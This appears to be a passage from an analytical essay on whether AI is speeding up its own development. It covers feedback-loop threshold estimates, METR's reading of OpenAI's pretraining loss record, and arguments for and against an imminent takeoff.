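Cunningham and colleagues estimated in September how strong the loop from better AI to faster research would have to be to sustain itself. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, and multiply three quantities:

(returns to research) × (research gain per point) × (points gained from efficiency) > 1

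For the returns to research, they assume that algorithmic efficiency has tripled each year while research inputs have also tripled, which gives ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. For the last quantity, they use the historical relationship between training compute and index scores. A model gains about 6.5 points when its training compute rises by a factor of e (about 2.72), or 4.5 points when it doubles. They assume that better algorithms help as much as extra compute. The condition becomes:

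1 × (research gain per point) × 6.5 > 1, so the gain must exceed 1/6.5 ≈ 0.15

Each extra point must therefore raise research productivity by about 15%. At that rate, a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency adds 0.065 points and so raises research productivity by 1%, which raises efficiency by another 1%.

To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. They assume AI gave engineers no clear uplift at the start of this period and a fourfold uplift by the end, the figure from Anthropic's survey. Since 4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09, each point added about 9%. A 1% rise in efficiency would then produce a further rise of only about 0.6%, so the feedback would fade.

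They think 9% is probably too high, because staff tend to overstate how much AI helps them and labour is only one input to research. With Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 on labour, the estimate would fall to about 5%. On the other hand, 9% is an average over more than a year, and the effect grew during that time. GPT-5 helped researchers far more than GPT-4 had, whereas GPT-2 helped them little more than GPT-1.

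The loop might have become strong enough since then, but this inference relies on the October polls, the weakest evidence, being accurate. It also again treats faster staff as equivalent to faster research. At the threshold, uplift doubles with every 4.5 points, so a doubling from Mythos 5 to Anthropic's newest model would exceed the threshold if the newer model scores less than 4.5 points higher.

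The threshold is uncertain too. If algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year, as Anson Ho guesses, the returns to research are about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, below the estimated 9%. It would rise to about 23% if research inputs were growing fivefold a year instead of threefold, which is possible now that companies give agents much more compute. The threshold would also be higher if much of the benefit of new algorithms depended on larger training runs.

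Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop probably can't sustain itself yet but is getting stronger. By their figures, it would have to be almost twice as strong to sustain itself. Naam calculated a much larger gap, a factor of 5 to 10, in the same month.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

In November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a record of its models' pretraining loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR calculated from these data, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

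This change is surprising because standard scaling laws imply a slowdown. In a simple scaling law, each tenfold increase in effective compute reduces loss by the same percentage. If effective compute had been growing tenfold a year, it would have to grow at least ten-millionfold a year for loss to fall seven times as fast. No company can add chips nearly that quickly, so better algorithms or data must explain most of the change.

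The record doesn't show how much of the improvement came from AI researchers. A single change, such as better training data for code, could greatly reduce loss on OpenAI's code without helping as much elsewhere. Loss falling seven times faster also doesn't mean that models became useful seven times faster.

However, one would expect a shortage of near-frontier experiments to hold back pretraining research the most. The record shows that researchers can still find large improvements there. To use this record as evidence about talent and compute, outsiders would also need to know how many experiments OpenAI ran and how large they were.

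### An early takeoff or a temporary boost

Mowshowitz takes METR's assessment as a sign that a takeoff may be close. METR found faster progress without faster growth in training compute and saw no clear obstacle ahead. Mowshowitz writes that a simple extrapolation suggests AI could fully automate its own development in less than a year. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extends Anthropic's figures on AI-led research and gets a later date. In Todd's projection, Claude would lead most of the research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

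Recent forecasts were also too low. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and skilled general forecasters gave 8%. METR's central estimate for Anthropic is below a threefold speed-up, but its range already reaches that level.

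METR's figure could also be too low. Some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and the index has sometimes understated the practical value of new models. So far the speed-up has come mainly from agents helping people. If agents start making major contributions on their own, talent could grow much faster than it did in 2026.

Sceptics can accept that the pace has doubled and still expect it to level off. If the staff's estimate is even roughly right, a huge increase in talent produced a modest increase in speed, which would make sense if compute were becoming the bottleneck. Anthropic also reports that Claude can match or beat skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but is much weaker at choosing goals.

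Sceptics can also question the benchmark evidence. The index covers mostly tasks with answers that are easy to check, where AI has improved fastest, and METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Some of the acceleration may also have come from new methods. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. People developed the first reasoning models, although AI may have helped with later ones.

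Measurements over the next year could help distinguish between some of these possibilities. For example, if talent rose to 100 times its original level, the Cobb-Douglas function and the CES function with ρ = −0.83 would no longer predict the same pace. But METR's current range of 1.3 to 3 is too wide for the difference to show up reliably, and compute will not stay fixed, so outsiders would still need more company data or randomised trials.
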